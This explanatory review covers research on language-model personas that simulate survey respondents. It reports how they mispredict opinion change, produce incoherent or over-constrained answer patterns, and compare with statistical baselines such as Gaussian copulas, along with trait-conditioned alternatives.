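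Five of the six models showed no overall lean in either direction, but they still missed by an average of 0.64 to 0.82 points on a five-point scale. The models made frequent small changes to their answers and drifted toward neutral, whereas people more often kept their original answer but moved further when they changed it.

Without the person's real first answer, none of the six models could work out the person's starting position from demographics and personality, and their predictions from invented starting positions were poor. This is a serious problem for personas with invented life stories, because all their starting positions are invented. Pohl and colleagues also warn that in simulations with many rounds, small errors in each round will move personas away from realistic positions even if they started there.

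Personas can also misrepresent which people change their answers. In one experiment in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, participants considered the other side of an issue. People with more extreme attitudes changed less, consistent with research on strong attitudes, while digital twins with more extreme attitudes changed more.

How much personas change their answers depends on what prompts the change. Bang and colleagues simulated an experiment in which news stories framed questions about government spending, for example by stressing crime or terrorism. The stories moved people's answers on the relevant question by 0.10 standard deviations on average. They moved the answers of Qwen's demographic personas by 0.64, and those of personas with settled views by 0.39 to 0.48.

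By contrast, simulated employees' ratings of how they felt followed daily events too weakly. Vaid and Whillans put 300 invented employees through six simulated workdays and had 34 models rate how engaged, creative and trusting each one felt at the end of each day. Daily events moved the ratings in the expected direction about three quarters of the time. But the correlation between an employee's events and ratings from day to day was only about 0.05, compared with 0.20 to 0.70 in published research on people. Rating the same day twice gave nearly identical results, so noise wasn't the cause. One model wrote all the daily diaries, which may partly explain the weak correlation. The study also had no real employees for comparison.

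In the most direct test, *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation*, Lin, Yin and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,034 US adults about their finances and the economy three times between September and November 2026. Between the second and third waves, Democrats won control of Congress and the stock market fell. The team had preregistered its analysis, and its system, ConsumerSim, predicted how each person's answers would change using only first-wave answers and public news.

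ConsumerSim uses a fixed rule, rather than the language model's judgment, to set how readily personas change their answers. For each persona, the model compares two undated news summaries from a month apart and judges which is better for that persona's outlook and whether the difference is large or small. The rule then changes the persona's previous answer with a base probability of 30 percent for a large difference, about 2 percent for a small one, and zero otherwise. This reflects how people behave, since between 68 and 85 percent of participants gave the same answer to each question four weeks later.

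Lin and colleagues compared the system with repeating each person's first score and with a method based on regression toward the mean. Very high and very low scores partly reflect error or a passing mood, so they tend to be less extreme next time. If scores average 80 in both waves and correlate at 0.7 between them, the best guess for the second score of someone who first scored 130 is 115.

| Prediction of each person's change over eight weeks | Typical error, in index points |
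|---|---|
| No change | 29.10 |
| ConsumerSim | 27.72 |
| Regression toward the mean | 25.14 |

ConsumerSim did better than assuming that nobody changes, but worse than a formula that used each person's first score but no news or other personal information. The formula had an advantage, because Lin and colleagues fitted it to other participants' actual changes, including the general drift in sentiment over those weeks.

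Lin and colleagues therefore prefer a measure that removes the effect of the starting score. Among people who started at the same level, the correlation between predicted and actual change was 0.089. Randomly swapping predictions among people with similar starting scores almost never produced a correlation that high, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. But the predictions account for less than 1 percent of the remaining variation in who changed. The correlation was higher (0.107) among people who followed economic news at least weekly, and about zero among those who didn't.

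The predictions for groups were much better. Across 14 comparisons, such as Democrats with Republicans or stockholders with everyone else, predicted and actual changes in the gap correlated at 0.93, or 0.77 without the comparisons involving party. The system still exaggerated the effect of the election, predicting that Democrats would gain 18.3 points on Republicans when they gained 11.2. Knowing how an event affects Democrats in general is useful for forecasting, but it does little to identify which Democrats will change their answers. Views about the economy also respond quickly to news, so changes in them may be easier to predict than changes in moral or political values.

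Data from the first wave partly predicted who would change. A regression trained on other participants' changes reached a correlation of 0.034 using demographics and economic circumstances, and 0.168 when Lin and colleagues added answers about optimism, financial security and similar traits. When they added the same kinds of traits to the personas, ConsumerSim's correlation fell from 0.089 to 0.040.

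## Whether a persona's answers fit together as one person's do

A persona can go wrong within a single interview, by giving answers that are each common among people but that nobody would give together.

Suppose that 70 of 100 people believe in God and 60 believe in heaven, and that everyone who believes in heaven also believes in God. A silicon sample could match both figures even if each persona's two answers were unrelated.

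| Believes in | People | Personas |
|---|---|---|
| God and heaven | 60 | 42 |
| God only | 10 | 28 |
| Heaven only | 0 | 18 |
| Neither | 30 | 12 |

In a poll, 70 percent of each group would say they believe in God and 60 percent would say they believe in heaven. But 18 of the personas believe in heaven and not in God, and none of the people do.

Answers can also fit together too neatly. Suppose half the public wants stricter gun laws and half wants higher taxes, but 40 people in 100 want only one of the two. If 50 personas want both and 50 want neither, the percentage for each question is right and every persona is believable, but no persona represents the 40 people who want only one.

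Comparing correlations would reveal both errors, but it can miss other differences when there are three or more questions. Suppose each person says yes to either none or exactly two of three questions, while each persona says yes to either exactly one or all three. If the four possible patterns in each group are equally common, both groups have the same percentage of yes answers to each question and the same correlation between any two questions, yet no persona gives the same three answers as any person.

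### The distance to the nearest persona

In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko compare whole respondents by treating each one as a point defined by 100 answers and measuring the distance between points. On an ordered scale, the distance between two answers is their difference divided by the scale's range, so 3 and 6 on a scale from 1 to 10 are 0.33 apart. For options with no order, the distance is 0 if the answers match and 1 if they don't. The distance between two respondents is the average over the questions both answered.

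For each person, they find the nearest persona. They then take the 95th percentile of these distances, which only 5 percent of people exceed. This focuses on the people whom the simulation represents worst, without letting one very unusual person decide the result. Finally, they divide by the same figure for people's distances from each other:

respondent coverage gap = 95th percentile of distance to nearest persona / 95th percentile of distance to nearest other person

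If the first figure is 0.25 and the second is 0.20, the gap is 0.25 / 0.20 = 1.25. The ideal gap is 1 rather than 0, and it means that the personas come as close to people as another sample of people would. The division is necessary because even a real person's answers to 100 questions rarely come close to matching anyone else's.

Kumagae and Kaneko used World Values Survey answers from 2,594 Americans and 2024 American National Election Studies answers from 5,453 Americans. They formed hundreds of groups whose members shared up to eight demographic facts, such as women in their thirties, and had six models generate 100 personas for each group. Each persona answered the questions one at a time, with up to three of its earlier answers in the prompt.

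They also generated respondents with three statistical methods. The first draws each answer independently from the shares in the human group, as in the example about God and heaven. The second, latent class analysis, sorts people into two types and draws each answer from the shares within a type. The third, a Gaussian copula, also reproduces the correlations between pairs of questions. It draws 100 correlated numbers from bell curves and turns each into an answer based on its position on the curve. If 70 percent of people say yes to a question, numbers that fall in the corresponding 70 percent of the curve become a yes.

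| Source of respondents | Values survey: coverage gap | Values survey: off-support ratio | Election survey: coverage gap | Election survey: off-support ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | 1.272 | 0.994 | 1.370 | 1.173 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.218 | 0.840 | 1.353 | 0.838 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.273 | 0.992 | 1.347 | 1.213 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 1.199 | 0.793 | 1.332 | 0.942 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.269 | 1.013 | 1.346 | 1.144 |
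| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.275 | 0.722 | 1.277 | 0.853 |
| Independent draws | 1.158 | 0.989 | 1.250 | 1.078 |
| Latent class analysis | 1.105 | 0.959 | 1.143 | 0.950 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.041 | 0.946 | 1.091 | 0.976 |
| Another human sample | 1.001 | 1.001 | 1.000 | 1.002 |

On both surveys, every model did worse than a baseline that draws each answer independently of the person's other answers. On the values survey, the models scored between 1.199 and 1.275, compared with 1.158 for the baseline (lower is better).

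The models did worse partly because they got the share of each group choosing each answer wrong, and partly because their answers fitted together badly. When Kumagae and Kaneko corrected these shares, the models' gaps on the values survey fell to between 1.126 and 1.150. These gaps are slightly smaller than the gap for independent draws, so the models capture something about which opinions go together, but they are still well above the copula's 1.041.

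Generating more personas narrows the gap only slowly. With 10,000 per group instead of 100, the three open models tested had gaps of 1.094 to 1.130 on the values survey, while independent draws reached 1.003. If the trend continued, those models would need at least 500,000 personas to cover 100 people as well as another 100 people do.

### Too typical or too strange

The off-support ratio in the table measures distance in the other direction, from each persona to the nearest person, and divides it by the same human figure. A ratio above 1 means some personas are unusually far from any real person. A ratio below 1 combined with a coverage gap above 1 means the personas cluster around typical people and leave out the rest, a pattern Kumagae and Kaneko call contraction.

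Llama-3.3-70B is the clearest case of contraction. On the values survey, its personas were closer to real people than any other model's (0.722), but it had the largest coverage gap (1.275). Gemma and Gemini contracted on both surveys too. The other three models fell outside the human range on the election survey, with ratios from 1.144 to 1.213, but their ratios were close to 1 on the values survey.

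The ratio doesn't detect contradictions. Independent draws scored 0.989 on the values survey, although they must produce some odd combinations of answers. Changing one answer out of 100 moves a respondent by at most about 0.01, so a persona who believes in heaven but not in God can still count as close to a real person. A persona has to be unusual across many answers at once to fall outside the human range.

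Adding randomness mostly replaces one failure with the other. Raising Qwen's temperature from 0.1 to 1.5 increased its off-support ratio on the values survey from 0.812 to 1.087 but reduced the coverage gap only from 1.290 to 1.257. Stronger models' answers contracted more. On the election survey, moving from gpt-5.4-nano to the full GPT-5.4 lowered the coverage gap from 1.390 to 1.262 and the off-support ratio from 1.189 to 0.838.

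### What group averages hide

Measures that look at one question at a time can't detect these failures. After the correction, all six models matched the human shares at least as well as the statistical methods, but they still had larger coverage gaps than the copula. Correlation measures can also miss these failures if they compare groups instead of individuals.

*Beyond Marginal Distributions*, by Williams and colleagues, uses a measure of this kind. For ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives, it calculates the average answer to each of 175 questions from the World Values Survey. For each pair of questions, it checks whether groups that score high on one also score high on the other. The score is the correlation between the human and simulated patterns.

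Williams and colleagues compared a small model, Phi-3-mini, prompted with the name of a group, with OpinionGPT, a set of versions fine-tuned on Reddit posts from members of each group. The fine-tuned versions better matched the distribution of answers to single questions for eight of the ten groups. But they scored only 0.090 on matching the pattern of correlations between answers, compared with 0.158 for the prompts and 0.999 for two halves of the human sample. With the questions combined into 12 topics, the fine-tuned versions scored about zero and the prompts 0.240.

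So a model that matches polls better may not match how opinions go together. The low scores are weak evidence about current models, because Phi-3-mini is small and dates from 2024. Kumagae and Kaneko calculated the same kind of score for newer models, using hundreds of American groups, and Gemma and Llama reached 0.67 to 0.69 on the values survey. The two sets of scores are hard to compare directly because the groups differ.

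A high score wouldn't show that any single persona is coherent, either. Suppose a researcher shuffles the answers to each question among all the women in their thirties. Each woman ends up with opinions from many others, but the group's averages stay the same, and so does the score. Kumagae and Kaneko prove this in general. In their study, answers drawn independently scored 0.994 on the values survey, almost the same as the 0.995 for two halves of the human sample. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that using group averages loses information, and suggest having each simulated respondent complete a whole survey.

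### How fair the coverage test is

The statistical methods had an advantage because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same respondents used to score them. To measure this advantage, they refitted the methods to 100 other members of each group, where the group was large enough. The copula's gap on the values survey rose from 1.047 to 1.088, still far below the best language model's 1.186. The language models did worse than every statistical method on both surveys, except that Llama tied with independent draws on the election survey.

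Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, also fitted a copula only to other respondents, but found a smaller gap between it and the language models. They gave 37 models the profiles of Lithuanian employees and had the models answer 68 questions about work and attitudes to change. On a score that combines six properties, including correlations and reliability, the best model reached 0.81, the copula 0.82, and the same employees' real answers 0.89. The best model's score somewhat overstates how well the models did, because it was picked from the 37 after they were scored.

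Like the decision trees in the interview study, both copulas needed other people's answers to every question, so they can't replace a language model on new questions. Their better scores show only that human answers have structure that the language models don't reproduce.

The prompts in the coverage study may also have made consistency harder, because a persona shown only three of its earlier answers can easily contradict the others. When Kumagae and Kaneko put all the earlier answers in the prompt, as Moon and colleagues do in Anthology, the gap narrowed for every model on both surveys. Gemma's fell from 1.205 to 1.113 on the values survey and Llama's from 1.274 to 1.156 on the election survey, both clearly better than independent draws. More reasoning also lowered gpt-5.4-nano's gap on the election survey from 1.390 to 1.253. But no model matched the copula in any setting.

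The models' ranking also depends on using the 95th percentile. At the median, which reflects how well a simulation covers ordinary people, the three models that contract beat independent draws on the values survey. Gemma, for example, scored 1.144, against 1.229 for the draws. A researcher interested only in common combinations of opinions might reasonably prefer those models, but they are a poor choice for studying minorities with unusual views.

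Kumagae and Kaneko didn't test backstories, and their models were instruction-tuned, so their results don't directly refute the Berkeley group's method. A varied pool of life stories might well reduce contraction, but nobody has shown this yet. The coverage gap would be a good way to test it.

### One dimension instead of many

Contraction leaves unusual people out of a group. Across a whole population, the more familiar problem is over-constraint, in which a persona's view on one issue predicts its views on other issues more reliably than it would for a real person.

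Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 models with people on 52 attitude questions from the 2024 General Social Survey. They measured constraint, or how closely answers are tied to one another, in two ways. The first is the share of the variation in answers that lies along a single dimension, the first principal component. For two questions with correlation r, this share is (1 + |r|) / 2, so it rises from 60 percent to 90 percent when r rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The second uses the determinant of the correlation matrix. For two questions, the determinant is 1 − r², which falls from 0.96 to 0.36 over the same range and would reach zero if one answer fully determined the other.

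The personas' answers were substantially more constrained than people's. They exaggerated the main dimension of disagreement and lacked the weaker ones. In American surveys, the main dimension usually runs roughly from left to right. The weaker dimensions account for people such as a churchgoing socialist or a libertarian who supports abortion rights.

Barrie and Cerina also found that controlling for the demographic traits in the prompt reduced constraint far more among personas than among people. This suggests that a persona's opinions go together largely because each follows from the same few demographic facts. Among real people with the same demographics, one opinion often still predicts another, perhaps because both come from the person's upbringing or a general distrust of government.

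This helps explain why the same kind of persona can look too coherent in a national sample but not coherent enough within a group. Demographics produce strong correlations between opinions across the whole population. Within a group whose members share those demographics, little besides the few earlier answers in the prompt connects one answer to another.

Bang and colleagues found that opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated among demographic personas as among people. GPT-6.1-Sol had the worst result, so better models alone don't seem to solve the problem. They also found that the usual remedies helped mainly by adding random answers. In the interview study by Park and colleagues, information about real individuals reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

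Over-constraint can lead researchers to false conclusions. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested whether one attitude appeared to affect another through a third. On four of the seven paths they tested, the personas' answers showed a statistically significant effect and people's answers did not. The personas' answers also predicted real people's answers worse, on average, than guessing the mean would (an R² of −0.14), while predictions based on other people's answers had an R² of 0.28.

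### Personas built from trait scores

If personas depend too heavily on a few demographic facts, it may help to give each one the underlying traits that connect people's answers. Bang and colleagues described these traits in sentences in the prompt. In *Beyond Persona Prompting*, Milano and Marocco (2026) trained a model to respond to them as numbers. They call the results latent-conditioned respondents because researchers infer the traits from answers and can't observe them directly. They studied personality, not values.

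They calculated five trait scores for each of 15,775 people from their answers to a 50-question Big Five personality test. They then trained a small add-on to an instruction-tuned model, leaving the model's own weights unchanged. The add-on uses the five scores to alter how the model processes a question. They trained it to raise the probability of the answers that people with those scores had given to 30 of the questions.

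To create a new respondent, the researchers draw five trait scores at random, keeping the correlations between traits found in people. The model then gives a probability to each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers draw an answer from those probabilities instead of taking the most likely one, which keeps the answers varied.

Milano and Marocco tested whether the simulated answers have the same structure as human ones. Factor analysis finds groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together and gives each question a loading, which measures how closely it follows each trait. They compared human and simulated loadings with Tucker's congruence coefficient:

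congruence = Σ(human loading × simulated loading) / √(Σ human loading² × Σ simulated loading²)

If three questions have loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 among people and 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6 in the simulation, the congruence is 0.74 / 0.94, or about 0.78. By convention, values from 0.85 to 0.94 indicate fair similarity, and higher values indicate near equality.

| Source of answers | 20 questions left out of training | 60 questions from another test |
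|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, no traits | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trait scores described in words | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trait scores listed as numbers | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B with trained add-on | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3-8B with trained add-on | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Small network without a language model | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Two halves of the human sample | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The trained add-on recovered much more of the human structure than a prompt containing the same trait scores. The small network received the same scores and training data but did badly on unseen questions, so what the language model has learned about the meaning of the questions must contribute to the add-on's result. The comparison with prompts is less convincing, because Milano and Marocco tested prompts only on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and a much larger model might follow a written description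 far better.

The 20 left-out questions also influenced the simulation, because the researchers calculated the trait scores from all 50 questions and used answers to the 20 to choose which version of the add-on to keep. They also supplied the correlations between traits, so reproducing those correlations is weak evidence that the simulation works. Milano and Marocco acknowledge this circularity. The second test is better evidence, since it used different questions and its human respondents answered in Czech. The add-on reproduced neuroticism poorly, with a congruence of about 0.75 on the left-out questions, compared with 0.98 between two human samples.

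Milano and Marocco gave the respondents questionnaires on grit, self-esteem, leadership and procrastination to see whether their answers showed links that nobody had supplied. The correlations with the five traits resembled published human ones, with an average similarity of 0.87. But a crude rule that all desirable qualities go together scored 0.82 on the same comparison, so they also measured each trait's effect while holding the others constant. Conscientiousness then had the strongest link to grit, and extraversion to leadership, in all ten trained versions, as expected from published research. The expected trait had the strongest link to self-esteem in only five versions, and to procrastination in only six.

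For grit, the simulation could be compared with 4,029 people who had answered the same questions. Grit correlated with conscientiousness at 0.56 among people and 0.54 in the simulation. It correlated with openness at 0.08 among people but 0.37 in the simulation, so the simulated traits were still somewhat too closely linked.

To apply the method to values, researchers would have to train the model on a large survey of people's values, and it is unclear whether five numbers could capture political and moral opinions as well as they capture personality. The trait scores in the simulated population are drawn at random, so each respondent is at best someone who could exist. A researcher could enter a real person's scores instead, but Milano and Marocco didn't test whether the model would then give that person's answers.
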